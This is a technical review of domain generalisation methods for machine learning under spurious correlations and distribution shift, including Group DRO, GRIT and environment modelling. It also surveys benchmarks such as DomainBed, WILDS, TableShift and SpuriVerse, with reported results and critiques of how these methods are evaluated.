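Kaur and colleagues prove a related result for recorded nuisance attributes, such as the lighting in each picture. An attribute may be unrelated to the label, be an effect of it, share a cause with it, or correlate with it because of how the data were selected. No single independence condition is valid in all four cases. Any method that enforces one fixed condition will therefore fail on some dataset, where it cannot find the best of the predictors that have equal error in every domain.

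One experiment tested several versions of a penalty on photographs of toys in which the lighting correlated with the type of toy. Every version made the features similar under different lighting, but each compared different sets of pictures.

| Pictures compared | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|
| All pictures | 72.7% |
| Pictures from the same domain | 76.2% |
| Pictures of the same type of toy | 79.7% |
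| Pictures of the same type of toy from the same domain | 85.4% |

The last version was the correct one for this graph, because each domain contained different toys. Ordinary training scored 65.5%, and 14 existing methods scored between 62.4% and 66.7%. Those methods did not use the recorded lighting, so their lower scores partly reflect missing information, not just the wrong penalty. The comparison among the four versions is fairer, since all four used the lighting. With a heavier penalty, a wrong version's accuracy could fall below 40%.

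The user has to specify how each attribute relates to the label, because whether an attribute is an effect of the label or shares a cause with it generally cannot be determined from the data. The user therefore needs some causal knowledge, though not a full causal graph.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give another reason why such methods often fail to beat ERM. In their model, a classifier can generalise only if it is the best possible one in every training domain and its features keep all the information about the stable part of the input. Matching and similar penalties are meant to enforce further conditions that would guarantee success, but nobody can verify those conditions with a few domains. Enforcing them may violate the two necessary conditions, as matching did when it ruled out a perfect classifier at both hospitals. Vuong and colleagues argue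 that ensembles, which combine several networks, do better because they help preserve the stable information.

Their argument assumes that unstable features add no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. This assumption fails on Coloured MNIST with its flipped labels, where the best classifier for each training domain uses colour. On such tasks, a method must lose some training accuracy to avoid relying on unstable features.

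### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) requires a group label for every training example. The groups are usually combinations of class and nuisance attribute, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The method minimises the expected loss $R_g$ of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta),$$

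where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst group. In practice the algorithm updates the network on all groups at each step, with more weight on those that have had larger losses. The objective covers any change in the groups' sizes but no change within a group, so it offers no protection if the camels start to appear in snow.

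The choice of groups matters as much as the objective. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier trained with robust optimisation over the two training domains still relied on colour, because colour predicted the label in both. If the groups were instead the four combinations of label and colour, a classifier that used only colour would get every example wrong in two of the groups. One that used only the digit's shape would get 25% wrong in each group, so the worst-group objective would favour shape.

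A large network can also satisfy the objective by memorising the small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the training loss is then close to zero in every group even though the network still relies on the spurious feature. Group DRO therefore needs either strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, or early stopping. Its developers also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tuned constant, because small groups usually generalise worse.

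Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, takes less computation. Practitioners train a network in the ordinary way, then refit only its final layer on a dataset with equal numbers from every group. The method assumes that the network has learned the stable features but gives the spurious ones too much weight. In its developers' experiments, it matched methods such as Group DRO using a balanced dataset a quarter of the size of the training set. They recommend refitting on data that the network has not seen. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset, since all the others must match it.

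### Corrections with eight examples per minority group

Delzer and Bender tested these corrections with far less data than earlier studies. For four of their tasks, they built 1,000-image datasets in which a nuisance attribute agreed with the class 98% of the time. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles, used a natural dataset with at least 93 training images per group. All the networks started from random weights and had ordinary training first. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, then accuracy on the worst group.

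| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% / 1.8% | 52.1% / 4.8% | 61.3% / 50.3% | 94.5% / 88.3% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% / 7.3% | 57.5% / 34.1% | 56.3% / 4.8% | 79.6% / 51.2% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% / 38.2% | 73.1% / 35.8% | 73.0% / 39.4% | 79.1% / 52.1% |
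| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% / 9.2% | 63.2% / 23.0% | 72.6% / 53.9% | 78.7% / 45.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle; its size | 72.5% / 48.1% | 82.7% / 70.8% | 79.2% / 66.7% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

The last column is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a generative model alters each image just enough to change the network's classification. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Many of these images fall into the minority groups, so they provide examples that the dataset lacks.

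CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets in the full study, which also included versions with a single minority group. However, the comparison favours CFKD. Bender co-developed the method, and the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no such source of knowledge about the minority groups. CFKD also failed on the version of the cancer task with one minority group, where its average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while last-layer retraining did best with 81.8%.

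The comparison also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. To test every method on the same networks, Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO after ordinary training rather than in place of it, and drew the balanced dataset for last-layer retraining from images the network had already seen. That dataset usually had only 32 images, and the network had usually memorised them all, so the loss was almost zero and retraining changed little. On the follicles, where the balanced dataset had 372 images and the network got some of them wrong, retraining raised average accuracy by ten points. The study is therefore better evidence about how these methods handle tiny groups than about how well either works in general.

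With two validation images per minority group, choosing between models is close to guesswork. A model that is right on only 40% of a minority group still has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right. Among 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97%. In the study, one correction method for the blond-hair task did best on the test images when applied at the sixth layer of the network, but best on the validation images when applied at the first. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to tune.

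Group labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them with an automated tool that clusters images by the parts of them the network relied on. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one minority group belonged to it.

### Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail

In theory, data augmentation lets developers avoid choosing a penalty or needing group labels. Wang and Veitch prove that it works for all three of their graphs if developers can vary the nuisance factors in every possible way, leave everything else unchanged, and require the model's features to stay the same under these changes. Real transformations rarely cover every factor, and some also change the correct label. For instance, recolouring a bird in an image can make it look like another species.

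A more flexible source of the same knowledge is a set of invariant pairs, such as photographs of one bird against two backgrounds. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, propose a method that applies them to the features of a fixed, pretrained network:

1. For each of the $k$ pairs, compute the difference $\delta_j$ between the two feature vectors.
2. From the matrix $\frac1k\sum_j\delta_j\delta_j^\top$, find the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most.
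3. Remove these directions from every feature vector and fit a classifier to what remains.

An older approach keeps all the features and adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_j(w^\top\delta_j)^2$, which discourages different predictions for the two members of a pair. The two approaches differ when the pairs are noisy. Suppose the mean squared difference within pairs is 4 along a direction that encodes the background and 1, because of noise, along a direction that encodes the bird's shape. With $r=1$, GRIT removes the background and keeps the shape. The penalty becomes $4\lambda w_1^2+\lambda w_2^2$, so it also shrinks the weight on the shape.

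If $r$ is too small, an unstable direction remains, and if it is too large, GRIT may remove useful information. Even with the right $r$, the pairs must show every kind of variation that the classifier should ignore. Under the paper's assumptions, the error from estimating the directions shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, but it also depends on how large the noise is relative to the weakest relevant variation.

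Bai and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of images in which the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. Adding 256 pairs of images that differed only in the background raised accuracy under a changed background from 45.4% to 88.5%, but lowered accuracy under a changed object from 76.0% to 68.4%, presumably because the classifier came to rely more on the object. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with these pairs, 43.8% with pairs that differed only in the object, and 71.9% with an equal mix of the two.

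On Coloured MNIST, 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours raised test accuracy from 17.0% to 67.9%, compared with 57.2% for the older penalty. On Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, 240 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. Group DRO, which uses labels for every group, reached 79.8% without any pairs and 81.9% when combined with GRIT. All these experiments used validation data with group labels or from separate colour domains to choose their settings.

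### Modelling the environment

Under concept shift, there may be no feature with a stable relation to the label. If hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, removing every trace of the hospital from the features does not change that. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, therefore model the effect of the domain instead of trying to eliminate it. For a yes-or-no label, with a logistic link, their model is

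$$P(Y=1\mid x,\gamma_e)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta^\top f(x)-\gamma_e\big)},\qquad \gamma_e\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

All domains share the network $f$ and the weights $\beta$, and $\gamma_e$ is a random intercept that makes a positive label more or less likely throughout domain $e$. A hospital with strict criteria would have a negative intercept, which would account for its lower rate of diagnoses without the network having to identify the hospital from its scans. Training estimates $\beta$, $f$ and the spread $\tau$ together.

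The intercept of a new hospital is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over all possible values. This moves the probability towards one half without changing which class is more likely. If $\beta^\top f(x)=2$, a model without intercepts would give a probability of 88%, whereas averaging with $\tau=2$ gives 78%. The more the intercepts vary across training domains, the less confident the model's predictions are in a new one.

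The method is designed for good average performance over new domains from the same population as the training domains, so it offers no worst-case protection. It also assumes that domains differ by a constant offset. In simulations where this held, the model came close to the best possible error. When the effect of the domain also depended on the input, the model still did better than ERM, IRM and V-REx but often fell well short of the optimum.

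Slavutsky and Blei also predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory tests, treating groups of molecules with the same core structure as domains. Their model had the highest accuracy on all four, from 77.1% to 90.8%, and the best-calibrated probabilities. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because giving every molecule the same probability could produce similar scores. On one test the model's accuracy was 86.6%, with no variation between runs to three decimals, and the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.120. If 13.4% of the molecules were active, giving every molecule a probability of 13.4% would produce the same accuracy and a squared error of 0.116. The scores on the other three tests are also close to what a constant prediction could achieve. The model may have avoided the other models' confident mistakes without learning much about the molecules.

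### Pretraining on broad data

Another option is to start from a network pretrained on a large and varied dataset. This might make a model more robust in two ways. Training at a larger scale may produce features that carry over to new conditions, or the pretraining data may already include the test conditions, such as cows on beaches, so that the model does not have to generalise to them.

Vuong and colleagues give sufficient conditions for generalising to new domains, one of which is that the training domains together contain every combination of stable and unstable features. A classifier that is optimal in all those domains is then also optimal in new ones, without a special penalty. The result already assumes unlimited data from each domain, so more examples of familiar combinations cannot make up for missing ones.

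A classifier can still rely on spurious correlations in its training data when its features come from a broadly pretrained model. Bai and colleagues' experiments on UrbanCars, Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Ordinary training on those features produced the 17.0% accuracy on Coloured MNIST and the 52.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. GRIT raised both scores by removing directions from the same features, without retraining CLIP. The features therefore already contained much of the information about digits and birds, but the classifier had relied on colour and background. This supports the premise of last-layer retraining, at least for a broadly pretrained network.

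These experiments used a single pretrained model, so they cannot show whether CLIP's features are useful because of the scale of its training or because its data included similar birds and backgrounds. Separating the two explanations requires comparing models pretrained on equally large datasets that differ in whether they include such birds and backgrounds.

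## Benchmarks for out-of-distribution robustness

The developers of most methods so far designed their own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. Benchmarks give every method the same data and rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of image tasks whose domains differ mainly in style or location. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers shifts that arise when people use models in practice, such as a new hospital or camera. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 tasks that use tables of records, from loan repayment to sepsis.

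Two newer benchmarks test models on more than a single image or table. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li et al., 2026) compares models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether irrelevant objects and backgrounds mislead models that answer questions about pictures. Other benchmarks alter or extend ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

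| Benchmark | What changes | Size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Drawing style, location, or an artificial change such as colour | 7 image datasets with 3 to 6 domains each | Average accuracy in the held-out domain |
| WILDS | Hospital, camera, user, region, year and others | 10 datasets with 5 to 120,084 domains each | Differs by dataset; often accuracy in the worst group |
| TableShift | Region, school, insurance, poverty level and others | 15 yes-or-no tasks | Accuracy and shift gap |
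| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, compression | 15 corruptions at 5 strengths | Error relative to an older network |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 images in 200 classes | Accuracy |
| MMDG-Bench | Kitchen, type of actor, machine conditions, source of video | 6 datasets, 95 pairings of training and test domains | Mostly accuracy |
| SpuriVerse | A misleading object, background or likeness | 124 correlations, 1,364 questions | Accuracy |

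### Scoring a method on an unseen domain

PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. To test a method on the sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proceed as follows:

1. Set the sketches aside, and split each of the other three domains into a part with 80% of the images and a part with 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the method's penalty. Train a network with each combination on the larger parts.
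3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule.
4. Measure the accuracy of that network on the sketches.

They do the same with each of the other domains held out, then average the four results. To measure how much the results vary by chance, they repeat the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. Their comparison of nine methods on seven datasets required training 45,900 networks.

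The third step is the hard one. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the distribution they care about, but here they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compare three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts of the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains extra networks, each without one of the training domains, and picks the settings that do best on average in the missing domains. A final network then uses those settings on all the training domains.
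- *Test-domain validation*, or oracle selection, picks the network with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain. It is not a valid way to compare methods for domain generalisation, but it indicates how much a better rule could gain.

On Coloured MNIST, IRM and ERM both scored about 52% with training-domain validation, which favours networks that rely on colour. With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, IRM scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2%. IRM clearly outperformed ERM only with oracle validation, which uses data from the test domain, scoring 70.2% against 58.5%.

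With oracle selection, IRM also averages slightly higher than ERM over all seven datasets, at 69.2% against 68.9%. This lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, and IRM's average on the other six datasets is 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

Tuning on the test domain can raise a method's score even if all the settings are equally good. If chance alone gives the accuracies of 20 networks a standard deviation of one point, the best network will score, on average, about 1.9 points above the mean. That is larger than the differences between most methods in DomainBed, so a comparison is unfair if only one method's developers tuned on the test domain.

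Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, describe a less obvious way for the same leak to occur. Researchers who have seen test results can narrow the range of settings before the official search begins, which makes the search look proper. Yu and colleagues suggest choosing one set of settings for several test domains, since it is harder to fit them all by luck. In four experiments, oracle selection with a single test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Requiring the same settings for three test domains reduced that advantage by 35% to 79%.

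WILDS uses another compromise. Its datasets often have enough domains to reserve some for validation alone. For the wildlife task, researchers train on photographs from one group of cameras, choose settings on a second group and test on a third. This works if the shift to the validation cameras resembles the shift to the test cameras.

### DomainBed's result

The table shows accuracy with training-domain validation for ERM, IRM and CORAL, the feature-matching method that had the highest average.

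| Dataset | Domains | Images (classes) | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 colour–label relations | 70,000 (2) | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 70,000 (10) | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 4 photograph collections | 10,729 (5) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 4 styles | 9,991 (7) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | 4 styles | 15,588 (65) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
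| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera locations | 24,788 (10) | 47.2% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 586,575 (345) | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Average | | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

None of the eight specialised methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. The figures were 63.8% and 64.7% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and 68.9% and 69.4% with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had little reason to favour ERM, since both had co-written the paper that introduced IRM.

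*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), beat the best scores in earlier papers on the four datasets it checked, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. It attributes this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. Many earlier papers had compared a new method with a weaker version of ERM. The same improvements might also help some of the specialised methods, so the result doesn't show that ERM is unbeatable.

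Some published gains shrink when other researchers rerun a method. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published score of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for a method called IB-ERM, compared with 46.1% for ERM. In the paper's own runs, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, so the lead fell from about ten points to about one.

Newer methods have sometimes outperformed those of 2020. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 86.4% for the more recent SAGM. But ordinary training (ERM) has improved too. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ERM, outperformed all recent leading methods on DomainBed. The paper describes ERM's strength as a persistent puzzle, and proves that pooling the domains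 is suboptimal when the right label for an input depends on the domain, because a model with information about the domain can then predict better.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) extends the comparison to motion-sensor data. No alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse. ERM++ came closest to a significant improvement, but its gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance.

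### Leaks through pretrained weights

Most of these image experiments start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the test domain also consists of photographs, the network may already have been trained on very similar labeled pictures.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing updating the entire network on the training domains with updating only the last layer, a method that relies more on what the network learned from ImageNet. If accuracy in the test domain mostly reflected the training domains, updating the entire network should give higher accuracy. On Office-Home its accuracy was lower (65.5% against 67.9%). On PACS the result depended on the test domain. Updating only the last layer did as well on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%), which look least like ImageNet.

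Consistent with this, when the initial network had learned from the ImageNet images without their labels, updating the whole network did better on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%. The comparison doesn't prove a leak in every case, because updating a whole network can also damage features that were useful for any photograph. Good pretrained features from any source help a developer who only wants an accurate model. But in a comparison of training methods, a method can score well just because it preserves those features.

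Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods starting from weights learned without labels, using several test domains where possible. The ranking changed considerably. Fishr fell from third to eighth, below ERM, and another method rose from seventh to second. SWAD ranked first both times, with an average of 69.0% in the new ranking against 65.7% for ERM. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not look for causal or invariant features. This suggests that ordinary training can be improved for new domains without causal methods.

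### Shifts met in deployment

Koh and colleagues argue that cartoons and recoloured digits do not represent the shifts that occur in deployment. They worked with specialists in each field to choose the WILDS datasets. The table lists seven of the ten datasets, and its last column gives the best out-of-distribution score among CORAL, IRM and Group DRO.

| Task and domains | Measure | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | Best of three other methods |
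|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species; 323 cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumours in tissue; 5 hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Activity of molecules; 120,084 core structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Toxic comments; 16 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites; regions and years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
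| Sentiment of reviews; 2,586 users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Code completion; 8,421 repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

ERM had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. The clearest exception is the toxic comments task, where Group DRO reached 70.0%. The groups in that task all appear in the training data and only their proportions change, and Group DRO was designed for this kind of shift. For comments and reviews, the in-distribution figure is the average accuracy across all groups or users, so the drop from that figure measures inequality between them.

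A drop in accuracy can also overstate the effect of distribution shift when the new domain is harder. In one WILDS task, models learn to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and are tested on other fields, including some in North America. Where wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, even for a model trained on local photographs. On such datasets, Koh and colleagues train a second model on a mixture that includes the test domains and compare both models on the same test images. The second model's accuracy on the wheat task was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the first. The shift therefore accounts for about 14 points, roughly a quarter of the first model's shortfall from 100%.

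Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets for their large drops in performance. They also describe several datasets where real shifts did little harm, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. The WILDS results therefore show how large the losses can be, but not how often shifts cause them.

On the tumour task, results at a single test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, more than the difference between ERM and Group DRO. Results also varied between hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a new ERM model reached 96.6% on held-out images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals.

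These figures understate what other approaches can do. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a list compiled from published results, includes scores of up to 95.4% for the test hospital as of 2024. ERM reached 92.1% with image augmentations chosen for the task. The entries may not all have followed the same rules, but they suggest that knowledge of how the slides vary helps more than a general-purpose penalty does.

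The animal and satellite tasks look harder. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapted CLIP to WILDS data with a few labelled examples per class. This improved classification, but both tasks remained difficult.

### Tables of records

TableShift uses tabular data rather than images, so there is less scope for leaks from ImageNet. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on its 15 tasks, choosing settings by accuracy on data from the training domains. The accuracy of the best tree-based models fell by as little as 1.25 points, when predicting income in a new region, and as much as 34.49 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. As with WILDS, task selection affects this range, because TableShift includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap in accuracy between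 the training domains and new ones.

No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, three popular programs that combine many decision trees and do not account for domains. Some robust methods reduced the shift gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy in the training domains, so the gap is meaningful only alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it. For example, a model with 85% accuracy in the training domains and 80% in the new one has a gap of −5 points. A model with 81% and 80% has a gap of −1 point, but it is no more accurate in the new domain and less accurate in the training domains.

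The gaps were largest where label frequencies changed most (correlation 0.71). Methods designed for label shift did not close the gaps and often reduced accuracy everywhere. As with the retinal photographs, part of a gap may come only from the new mix of cases. Gardner and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy in the training domains tended to do better in the new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

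*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pretrained on many tables, using three TableShift tasks. All nine performed worse under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift.

### Corruptions and renditions of ImageNet

Researchers usually use the ImageNet variants to test a network already trained on ordinary photographs, without further training. The variants contain altered or unusual images of the same classes. ImageNet-C, released in 2019 by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five strengths. Its score divides a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the ratios. A network can do well on clean images and still score poorly. ImageNet-R replaces photographs with renditions such as line drawings, on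 which a network that recognises dogs mainly by the texture of their fur may fail.

Tests such as ImageNet-C isolate one change at a time, which makes causes easier to study. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images helped with real blurry photographs. However, they also cite models that withstood corruptions and failed when the dataset changed, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well in a new hospital or region.

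### Several types of input

MMDG-Bench, released in May 2026, applies DomainBed's approach to models that combine different types of input. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, and chose settings using validation data from the training domains. The table shows ERM, two specialised methods and an oracle, which here means a model trained on the test domain.

| Task | Inputs | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Oracle |
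|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unfamiliar kitchen | Video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoons | Video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Faults in a motor under new conditions | Vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new set of videos | Video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues' results are more favourable to specialised methods than their conclusion, which is that such methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, as in DomainBed. The best method beat ERM by one point on sentiment, by two to six on actions and by eight on motor faults. Choosing the best method after seeing the results exaggerates these leads. MBCD, for example, did best on the kitchen data but worse than ERM on motor faults. However, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each beat ERM in all ten comparisons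 of average scores, with MOOSA ahead by a mean of 3.5 points.

One possible reason is that several of these methods address a problem that arises only when a task has more than one type of input. During training, the network can come to rely on one type and learn little from the others. Correcting this could also improve accuracy in familiar domains, so the gains don't necessarily show that a method learned more stable features.

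All the methods remained fragile. On the task with people, animals and cartoons, blurring the video reduced accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and removing it reduced accuracy by 37 to 44 points. The SimMMDG method ranked second on clean inputs but seventh under corruption. Accuracy also depended on the variety of the training data. When Dong and colleagues trained on one set of motor conditions instead of three, accuracy in the hardest case was between 2% and 18%.

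Without any training on the task, CLIP scored 91.1% on the actions of people, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best trained method. On the kitchen videos, the best of five pretrained models reached only 39.7%, well below ERM. These results fit the idea that broad pretraining helps most when it already covers the new domain, since pictures of animals and cartoons are common on the web and close-up video of someone's hands at a worktop is much rarer.

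### Misleading cues in vision-language models

It is hard to say which domains are new to a model pretrained on much of the web, so SpuriVerse starts from a model's mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o classified 1,717 of the errors as due to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases. In one example, a picture shows a person with an umbrella under a visible sun, and a model answers that it is raining.

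For each case, the researchers then generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by at least 30 points. This check is useful, but a case can pass it by chance. A model that is right half the time with or without the feature has a 13% chance of showing such a drop over ten independent pairs. With three such models, independent of each other, the chance that at least one does is 35%.

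All 15 models in the study did worse than random guessing on the 124 original questions. The best two scored 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing. This is partly because the benchmark consists of questions GPT-4o had got wrong, which especially affects GPT-4o's own score of 15.3%. The synthetic pictures with misleading features are a fairer test. On these, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and o3, a later OpenAI model, scored 50.0%, compared with 82.7% and 85.5% on ordinary questions. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not describe current systems.

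Prompting GPT-4o to look for spurious features and avoid relying on them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the correlations and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, new correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, new correlations | Llama, ordinary questions |
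|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary pictures | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on varied misleading pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unfamiliar correlations, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues infer that the models learned a general habit of ignoring shortcuts and using the whole scene, and that some of their ordinary accuracy had depended on those shortcuts. A model that learned only to avoid the most obvious answer could show a similar pattern, because that answer is usually wrong in the misleading pictures, and the model would then lose accuracy on questions where it is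 right. Adding ordinary pictures to the training makes avoiding the obvious answer less useful, and it recovered about half of Qwen's loss while keeping most of the gain. The test on unfamiliar correlations had only about 25 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

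## Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations

Ordinary training (ERM) did about as well as most specialised methods on DomainBed and WILDS. This may be because spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice, or because they also held in the test domains, so that a model lost nothing by relying on them. To find out which is true, researchers have compared how large numbers of models perform in the training domains and in new ones.

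### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets they took three steps:

1. Train many models on the first dataset, varying the architecture, the settings, the amount of data and the length of training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first dataset and on data from the second.
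3. Plot one accuracy against the other, with a point for each model.

They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33, so differences near 100% take up more space. On this scale the points often lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + c.$$

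The line usually runs below the diagonal, so models still lose accuracy. With $m=1$ and $c=-0.5$, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the training distribution would have 78% on the new one, and a model with 99% would have 97%.

The table gives some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
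|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A later collection made in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later collection made in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

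Earlier theory had not predicted such regularity. It bounded the gap between the two accuracies using a distance between the distributions, which allowed wide scatter. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or training it for longer moved it along the line but not off it.

The pattern did not hold on the WILDS tumour task, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had between about 50% and 95% at the new one. It also did not hold on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise.

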